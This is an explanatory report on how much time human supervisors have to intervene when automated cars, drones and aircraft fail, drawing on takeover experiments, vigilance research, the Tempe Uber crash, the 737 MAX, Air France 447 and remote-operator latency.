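The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment by which an intervention must be complete to prevent the harm. If a lorry has broken down in the lane ahead, the budget starts when a camera or the driver could first see the lorry and ends when the car would hit it at its present speed.

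| Term | What happens | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | The hazard develops | Speed, sensor range, how suddenly the hazard appears |
| Detection | The person notices that something is wrong | Alarms, and whether the person is watching |
| Understanding | The person works out what is wrong | The display, training, how complicated the scene is |
| Decision | The person chooses a response | Procedures, experience, authority to act |
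| Latency | Data travel to the person and a command travels back | The network (almost nothing for a person on board) |
| Manoeuvre | The machine brakes, turns or climbs | Speed, brakes, tyres, road surface or air |

The company that designs the machine controls most of the factors that determine how much time a human has to intervene, because it chooses the top speed, sensors, alarm and display. The supervisor mainly controls their own attention. No one controls how suddenly a hazard appears, as when a child runs out from behind a van.

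The sum is accurate only if each step starts after the previous one ends. People can overlap the steps, for instance by braking before they know what an alarm means. This saves time, but braking may be the wrong response. A supervisor who waits for an alert also has less time to intervene, because the machine takes time to notice the problem.

### A car at two speeds

These are the distances a car covers during typical delays, and while braking to a stop at 6 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road:

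| | At 65 mph (29 m/s) | At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 milliseconds of latency | 7 m | 3 m |
| One second | 29 m | 13 m |
| Ten seconds | 290 m | 134 m |
| Braking to a stop | 70 m | 15 m |

Suppose the broken-down lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead. At 65 mph the car would reach it in 3.4 seconds. Braking to a stop takes 4.8 seconds, but in that time the car covers only the distance it would cover in 2.4 seconds at full speed. That leaves 1.0 second for the person and the radio link. If the supervisor is remote and latency is 250 milliseconds in each direction, the link uses half of that second. In general, the time left is D/v − v/(2a), where D is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the braking rate.

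At 30 mph, the car covers the same 100 metres in 7.5 seconds. Allowing for braking takes 1.1 seconds from that and leaves the person 6.3 seconds to react. That is about six times as long as at 65 mph, though the speed is only a little less than half. Slowing down early is the easiest way to give a person more time, but bad roads reduce that time. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s², stopping from 65 mph takes 106 metres, so the car could not stop within 100 metres even if the person reacted instantly.

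A late intervention can still make a crash less severe. If the driver at 65 mph starts to brake after two seconds instead of one, the car hits the lorry at about 41 mph, with roughly 40 percent of its original kinetic energy.

### An aircraft on a collision course

A car can avoid a collision by stopping, but a drone that stops in an aeroplane's path can still be hit. The aeroplane's speed also reduces the time a human has to intervene.

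Take a survey drone flying at 35 m/s towards a light aircraft that is coming the other way at 60 m/s. They close at 95 m/s, so if the drone's sensors pick up the aircraft 2 km away, the two will meet in 21 seconds. If the drone must descend 75 metres to pass safely, and sinks at 5 m/s, the manoeuvre takes 15 of those seconds. The remote pilot has 6 seconds left, or 4 if the link takes a second each way. If the sensors pick up the aircraft only at 1 km, the descent takes longer than the whole budget, with or without a person. An aircraft that approaches from behind closes at just 25 m/s, and then 2 km gives 80 seconds. (All these figures are illustrative.)

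Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would begin to respond within five seconds of the first instruction.

### How long drivers take to respond

Most of the evidence on human response times comes from takeover experiments. A volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often reading or using a tablet, while the software drives. Then the system issues a takeover request, or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time the response.

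*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeover time, with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the request or the critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 79 metres.

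In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers using a handheld device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. They took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to a request they could only see than to one they could hear or feel, although this result comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

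The effect of practice makes the average hard to apply to real driving. Most of the 129 studies put each driver through several conditions, but the owner of a real car might get an urgent request only once in several months, so the driver's first response is the relevant one.

Drivers also took longer to take over when the situation was less urgent, averaging 3.95 seconds in low-urgency situations and 2.25 seconds in highly urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers who are able to respond quickly are less motivated to do so when they have time to spare, and they check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. The 2.72 seconds therefore doesn't measure how fast people can take over or how long they need to do it well.

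### The slow tail

Averages are also the wrong statistic for safety, because a system that gives every driver 2.72 seconds gives too little time to those who need more. Each of the 520 figures is the average of a group, so individual drivers varied more widely than the range suggests. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues say that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget.

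*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long individual drivers took to resume control without time pressure. In the study, 26 people drove on a simulated motorway, either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper, and were asked to take over when nothing was wrong. They were travelling at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels 59 metres in the shorter time and 804 metres in the longer.

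Drivers reading a newspaper were slower overall, and their response times varied more. Inverse's *It Takes 25 Seconds for Humans to Resume Control from Autonomous Cars* gives a range of about 2 to 25 seconds without the newspaper and 3 to 21 seconds with it. The slowest response therefore seems to have come from a driver who was not reading, so banning newspapers would not have eliminated the longest delays.

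The 25.7-second figure comes from drivers who had no reason to hurry, so it doesn't show how long a person needs in an emergency. But the experiment may also make drivers look quicker than they are, because requests came every 30 to 45 seconds and nobody had time to forget about them. The study is most safely applied to planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit. For these, the researchers warn against copying the short notice used in emergency experiments, because a driver given only seven seconds might swerve or brake harshly on a road where there was no danger.

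### Hands back on the wheel, and knowing what is going on

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note that researchers define this start in two ways. Some end the interval when the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands back on the wheel. Others end it at the driver's first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way.

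The choice of measure matters because putting hands on the wheel is close to a reflex, so the time it takes changes little between scenarios. The time to a deliberate response grows with the difficulty of the scene, and measuring only hands on the wheel can miss that increase. In one experiment from the review, Körber and colleagues (2016) found that young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41 seconds.

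Even the stricter measure does not capture whether the driver understands the situation. A driver who turns the wheel by three degrees has started to steer, but may not know what is in the next lane. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given a seven-second budget had poor awareness of the situation, although on average they had intervened within three seconds. Fast responses can also be bad. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled found severe steering or braking when the time budget was short.

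Liang and colleagues split the time budget into takeover time and a buffer, which the driver uses to stabilise the car and carry out the manoeuvre. Across the experiments they compare, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the average buffer implied by the researchers' recommendations was 6.00 seconds. Takeover time, which is what most experiments measure, is therefore less than a third of the time the driver needs. The recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the scenarios differ and partly because some researchers aimed to avoid crashes while others aimed for comfort.

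More time doesn't always help, because drivers who get a request too early may see no reason for it, treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the amount of warning time to the driver and the traffic. This is sensible, but the car would have to predict, before issuing the request, how long the driver will take to respond, and cameras and heart-rate monitors cannot yet reliably show what the driver is thinking.

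Takeover times on real roads may differ from those in simulators. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from that data, compared with the simulator average of 2.72 seconds. Part of the gap may be due to who was driving. The real cars were test vehicles with safety drivers at the wheel, whose times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

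### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 is the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation), the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning an automatic stop. In a severe failure, it can begin to stop at once.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average in Zhang and colleagues and slightly more than the 8.65-second total of takeover time and buffer in Liang and colleagues. The slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton took more than twice that long, so the evidence would contradict a promise that every driver will be ready in ten seconds.

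But the rule doesn't depend on that promise, because the system has to keep driving during the ten seconds and stop the car itself if nobody takes over. A driver who took 25.7 seconds to take over at 70 mph would probably find the car already stopped. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this stop, the car would come to rest about 18 seconds after the request.

The harder requirement is on the system. The regulation allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, at which a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The system can use a map to request a takeover well before the motorway ends, for example 2 km ahead, but it cannot give ten seconds' notice of a mattress that has just fallen off a trailer. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

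### Latency

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about the remote staff who help their driverless vehicles, covering staffing, licences and latency. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out the answers. The last column below adds the latency in both directions and converts the total into distance.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Distance at 30 mph during a round trip |
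|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 3–4 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not published | 4 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not published | 7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | 5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | Not published | 5 m |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published | |

The office is right that no federal standard exists, and it treats the spread in round-trip times as a sign that every company is setting its own safety threshold. But the longest typical round trip here is half a second, and the person takes much longer than that. Waymo told the senator that the average time between a request and an answer, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". A car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in five seconds, and cutting 100 milliseconds from the link would reduce that by a little over one metre.

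Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about how much distance affects latency. The company argues that the route through the network matters more than miles, and notes that its US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that latency is two-thirds higher for the staff abroad, who work in the Philippines. Both are partly right. Light in a glass fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 km from the western United States to the Philippines, so distance alone can account for more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

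The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says in its report that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It cites Neumeier and colleagues (2019), who had 28 people steer in a simulator with various delays and found that they already drove worse at about 300 milliseconds. This is reasonable evidence that delay harms remote steering, but a small simulator study cannot show at what latency remote driving becomes dangerous. Almost all of the companies' remote staff also only give advice rather than drive, and the office acknowledges that no research has found a dangerous latency for giving advice.

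Tesla is the exception, since it lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds and can stop in another 1.7 metres, so the speed limit provides much of the safety benefit of a faster link. Tesla's letter gives no latency figure, so it is impossible to check how much margin is left.

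The other companies mainly argue that nobody's safety depends on a quick answer from a remote worker. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if a remote specialist fails to respond to one of Aurora's trucks, the truck should remain safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. In their letters, Zoox says that its staff do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, and Waymo says that requests to its staff are not meant for collision avoidance. If that is true, human response time does not add to the time needed to react to an urgent hazard. The argument holds only if the vehicle can reach a safe place unaided and rejects advice that is wrong or out of date. The second condition should be tested, because a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after receiving incorrect information from a remote assistant.

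### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

A designer who relies on a person to intervene has to assume how quickly that person will recognise a fault. Boeing's assumption about the 737 MAX was wrong, and the crashes that followed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people in total.

The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor was faulty, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was still climbing away from the airport. MCAS was ordinary automation without machine learning, but the pilots were on the loop.

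Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they had memorised a procedure, and to react within about four seconds. The procedure includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

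MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds had to undo less than half of that movement, while one who reacted after ten had to undo all of it. If the pilot corrected the stabiliser without switching off its motor, MCAS could move it again five seconds later.

In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board partly explained why trained pilots would take so long to respond. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions, it moved the stabiliser in the simulator but left out the other effects of a failed sensor. In the real aircraft the control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out the cause from several symptoms, and before the first crash Boeing had not told them in its manuals that MCAS existed. They certainly noticed that something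 was wrong, but the time allowed for understanding the problem was too short.

The Ethiopian crew identified the stabiliser as the problem and switched off its motor, but the delay had used up the time they had to intervene. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual wheel, their remaining means of moving the stabiliser, too hard to turn.

Boeing's redesign compares readings from two sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too high, and limits its force so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The fix also included better training, but the software changes matter more here because they make a fault survivable even when pilots respond slowly.

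### Hazards that leave no room for a person

The same subtraction shows who can deal with each hazard. The cases in this table are illustrative, and the last column is a judgement based on the experiments above.

| Hazard | Time budget | Left after the manoeuvre | Who can prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child steps out 20 m ahead of a car at 30 mph | 1.5 s | 0.4 s | The onboard system |
| A stationary lorry appears 100 m ahead at 65 mph | 3.4 s | 1.0 s | The onboard system; an alert driver may reduce the impact |
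| The same lorry at 30 mph | 7.5 s | 6.3 s | A driver who is watching |
| An aircraft approaches a drone head-on from 2 km | 21 s | 6 s | The onboard system; a remote pilot only if already watching |
| The motorway ends in 2 km, at 65 mph | 69 s | 66 s | A driver who was reading |
| A van blocks the lane and the car has stopped | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | A remote assistant |

In the example of the child, a human has 0.4 seconds to respond, but the fastest group average in Zhang and colleagues was 0.69 seconds. No alarm, training or faster network would close that gap, so the car has to brake by itself. The system also has to act by itself when another vehicle cuts in sharply, a tyre bursts, or a multicopter loses a motor and must rebalance before it tips over. A person will be too late for more hazards when supervising remotely than when driving on board, and when waiting for a request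 than when already watching.

A supervisor also can't react in time to correct the onboard system when it misjudges one of these hazards. If a car brakes hard on a motorway because it has mistaken a shadow for a wall, the driver behind has to react before the braking car's supervisor has understood what happened. The designer therefore has to show through testing that the system brakes when, and only when, it should.

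## Whether a rarely needed supervisor stays alert

Having several seconds to respond to a hazard helps only if the supervisor is watching, suspects that the machine may be wrong and knows how to take over. A supervisor with little to do can lose all three. Attention falls during a long watch, trust grows while nothing goes wrong, and skill and awareness fade when the machine does the work. People often call all of these problems complacency, but they need different remedies. For example, a rest break may restore a pilot's attention but won't improve their manual flying skills.

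### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more echoes the longer they watched. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. The men missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in each of the other three.

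Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's watchers had no automation to trust and needed almost no skill, so the test isolates attention. The effect was modest, as the typical watcher went from missing two signals in twelve to missing three.

The effect also appears in driving, even though a road is more interesting to watch than a blank dial. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people in a driving simulator to monitor an automated car for 40 minutes and report vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. As the drive went on, the participants detected fewer of these hazards and responded more slowly.

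### Trust that grows without incident

Someone who is wide awake may still stop checking a machine that has always been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated cockpit in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while software dealt with engine faults, and they had to notice when the software missed one. They caught about 33 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the software was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. This suggests that people with other things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems dependable, which is often sensible.

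Automation bias is a related error, in which a person relies on the machine's output instead of checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. Of the events the aid failed to report, students with the aid noticed 59 percent, while students without it noticed 97 percent. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges were correct and in plain view.

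Drivers on real roads, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, also relax with experience. Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent people cars with driver assistance for four weeks. Drivers of a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Only ten people drove that car, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

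### Skill and awareness of the situation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to an operator whose job is to monitor a process and take over when it fails. An experienced operator moves an industrial process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects, and the output swings above and below its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something is already wrong, which may call for unusual actions.

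A supervisor's awareness can fade within a single session. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system whose help ranged from none, through advice, to full automation. The system then failed. People who had worked with full automation took longer to make their next decision than those who had worked without help. They could report the basic facts about as well, but they understood less of what those facts meant. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

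The claim about physical skills needs a qualification, because pilots' thinking skills seem to decay before their manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly still good, even though they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures.

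### The paradox of reliable automation

Together, these findings suggest that the more reliable a system becomes, the worse prepared its supervisor is for the rare failure. This argument holds only if attention, suspicion and skill fade without use, a more reliable system gives the supervisor fewer occasions to use them, and the remaining failures are at least as hard to handle as the ones engineers have removed.

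The experiments support the first premise, except for well-practised hand skills. The second holds unless an employer gives the supervisor other practice. The third is plausible because engineers tend to fix common faults first, though a rare fault can be simple, such as a burst tyre.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises research from control rooms, air traffic control and aviation. It concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rare. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and worsened performance when it failed.

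Making a system more reliable can reduce or increase accidents, depending on how much less attentive its supervisor becomes. The number of accidents is roughly the number of failures multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. In an invented example, a system fails 1,000 times in a million hours and the supervisor misses 10 percent of the failures, causing 100 accidents. If engineers cut the failures to 100 and the supervisor then misses half of them, accidents fall to 50. But if the supervisor had originally missed just 1 percent, accidents would rise from 10 to 50. The dangerous stage is therefore when a machine is reliable enough that an excellent supervisor stops paying close attention, but still fails too often to run without one.

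### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber was testing at that stage in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its modified Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes before the crash.

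The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object; the software predicts it will stay still | Looking down |
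| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the path; detects an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
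| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not included jaywalking among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian.

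Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. If the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the crash's severity. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software drove, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. This left the driver as the main protection against this kind of error. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

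While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same section of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

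The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash that killed Herzberg or reduced the impact. At the low end, the driver comes out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and must be braking fully within 1.9 seconds. This limit is slightly strict, because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds of braking as if the car kept its speed. Calculating from distance instead gives about 2.6 seconds. Either would be tight for someone who was reading, but reasonable for someone watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber's procedures required.

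The NTSB calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Of the three mechanisms, trust fits this case best. The show started before the car reached a public road, so Vasquez's attention did not wear out on the drive, and pressing the brake took no rare skill. Uber checked its cabin video infrequently, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 other operators breaking the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The company had also removed the second employee from its test cars about five months before the crash, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed Vasquez's video.

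Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were watching their instruments when they had to take over. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. At 02:10:05 UTC, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected with an alarm. The flight controls also switched to "alternate law", a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling.

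About a second after the autopilot disconnected, one copilot announced that he had the controls. This was an excellent response by the measure used in takeover experiments, but he then handled the aircraft badly. According to the French investigation bureau, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he made rapid, large roll inputs and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within 10 seconds. Investigators attributed the excessive inputs to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection".

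He only had to roughly keep the existing pitch and thrust for the aircraft to fly on safely until the ice cleared, which took about a minute. Instead the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that the aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the disconnection. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

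A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never discussed it. They may have thought it was false or, as AeroSafety World (2012) explains, may have mistaken the shaking of a stalled aircraft for a sign that they were flying too fast. The warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept, and it could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and did not work out the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

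This was a failure of awareness and skill, but not quite the decay Bainbridge described, because neither copilot had any training to forget in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. The autopilot normally flew the aircraft at that height. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the failure was not inevitable.

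In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

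### Keeping the supervisor's eyes on the road

Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. After the crash, Uber adopted a similar camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

If such a camera had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last glance, she would have looked up about three seconds before impact and had a little under two seconds to start braking. That might have been enough, but the reports would probably have helped more, because her earlier glances would have revealed her phone use long before the car reached Herzberg. Uber has not published any measurements of the camera's effect.

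Experiments elsewhere show that reminders change where people look more reliably than what they expect. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the automated car failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking straight at it, so an eye-tracking camera would have rated them attentive.

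Drivers also learn how little they need to do to avoid a monitoring system's warnings. In a month-long study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2024), 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time checked mainly for pressure on the steering wheel. They triggered more than 3,800 reminders, but fewer escalated to stronger warnings as the weeks passed, because drivers had learned to respond just in time. Some then went back to what they had been doing. A camera is harder to get around than a steering-wheel sensor, but it can't detect whether a driver is thinking about the road.

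### Breaks, tasks and practice

Shorter watches help people stay alert. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour of work with half an hour of rest, their detection stayed close to its starting level. Few employers give breaks this often. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Even Mackworth's schedule would not have helped in Tempe, because the driver was not watching from the start.

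Doing the task by hand for a while can also restore people's monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to people for ten minutes mid-session, and afterwards those people caught more of the automation's failures. The work has to require thought, however. Asking people to approve everything keeps them busy, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue" among users of software agents, who stop reading what they approve. The paper also cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. It proposes deliberate pauses at important steps, staff rotation and practice that preserves expertise. These proposals follow from the older experiments, but the paper is a position paper and does not measure whether they work for agents.

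People trust automation less after they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might, but some students in both groups still followed a wrong diagnosis. In Tempe, Vasquez had practised for jaywalkers in Uber's training, which used motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but this practice could not help her while she was looking at her console.

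Training is more useful when the difficulty lies in handling the failure. *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that French investigators responded to Flight 447 by calling for training that helps crews recognise and cope with unexpected events. Landman and colleagues (2018) gave 20 pilots the same manoeuvres to practise, but only half practised them in varied and unpredictable scenarios. That half coped better with a new, unexpected problem in the simulator. An airline that announces each engine failure before the exercise may therefore not be preparing its pilots for unexpected ones.

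An alert that gives the reason for a problem can also shorten the time a person needs to understand it. Koo and colleagues (2015) had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked automatically. People drove better after a message about the cause, such as an obstacle ahead, than after one that only described the car's action. They drove most safely when they heard both, but they disliked hearing both. On Flight 447, the pilots received no plain message that the airspeed readings disagreed, although the computers had detected it.

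### Waiting to be asked

Another approach is to stop asking people to watch, as in a Level 3 car. The supervisor can then read a book until the system requests help, and the vigilance decrement no longer matters. The Tempe drive offers some support for this idea. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software signaled that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She could respond to a request, but she received none about Herzberg until 0.2 seconds before impact.

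A system that does not detect its own error does not request human help. According to the NTSB, Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. It predicted Herzberg's path confidently but wrongly, and it was not designed to alert anyone when its classification of her kept changing.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former safety adviser to the US road regulator, describes a similar error from March 2023, when a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that showed the true position. The essay says that self-driving cars stop when they cannot resolve an uncertainty, so its broader claim that such systems cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough is too sweeping. But when a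 car resolves an uncertainty wrongly, nothing prompts it to stop or call anyone.

Designers sometimes have good reasons not to have a system alert the driver. In January 2025, the US road regulator reported that Ford's BlueCruise was designed not to respond to some distant stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to avoid false alarms. The regulator was investigating fatal night-time crashes into stationary cars. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so its driver is supposed to notice the stopped car without being prompted. A driver who has come to expect the system to ask for help may look up too late.

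Requests also do nothing for skill. Flight 447's autopilot announced its disconnection clearly, and the pilots answered at once.

Whether a system should request help or have someone watch it therefore depends on what share of its own failures it detects. Suppose, using rates that are also invented, that a watching supervisor misses half of all failures, while a supervisor who receives a request mishandles 5 percent of them. If nobody catches the failures that the system overlooks, requests are safer once the system detects more than about 53 percent of its failures in time. If the watching supervisor misses only 10 percent, the system must detect more than about 95 percent. A manufacturer can estimate its system's detection rate only by looking for failures that triggered no request, for example by comparing the software's record of each drive with what was on the road.

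## What a remote supervisor of a driverless car may do

Most companies that run driverless cars rely on the car's software to request help from remote staff, who work in operations centres, sometimes in another country. Depending on the company, these staff may only answer questions from the software, or they may be able to drive the car remotely. Seven companies described their arrangements in letters replying to Senator Markey.

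### From answering a question to driving the car

The table runs from the weakest authority to the strongest. The right-hand column is an inference from how the companies describe their systems.

| What the person may do | Who has the last word | If the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | The software, which can ignore the answer | The car may act on a false fact |
| Suggest a path | The software | It should refuse a blocked path but may follow an unwise one |
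| Approve an unusual manoeuvre | Either can prevent it | A wrong yes removes one of two checks; a wrong no leaves the car waiting |
| Command a stop | The person on whether to stop, the software on how | The car blocks traffic or stops somewhere dangerous |
| Drive remotely | The person, within limits that the software enforces | The car goes where it shouldn't, at low speed |

The simplest requests are for facts. According to Waymo's letter, for example, its agents check whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean. A mistake about either does little harm. Other questions are about traffic, and the car's next move may depend on the answer.

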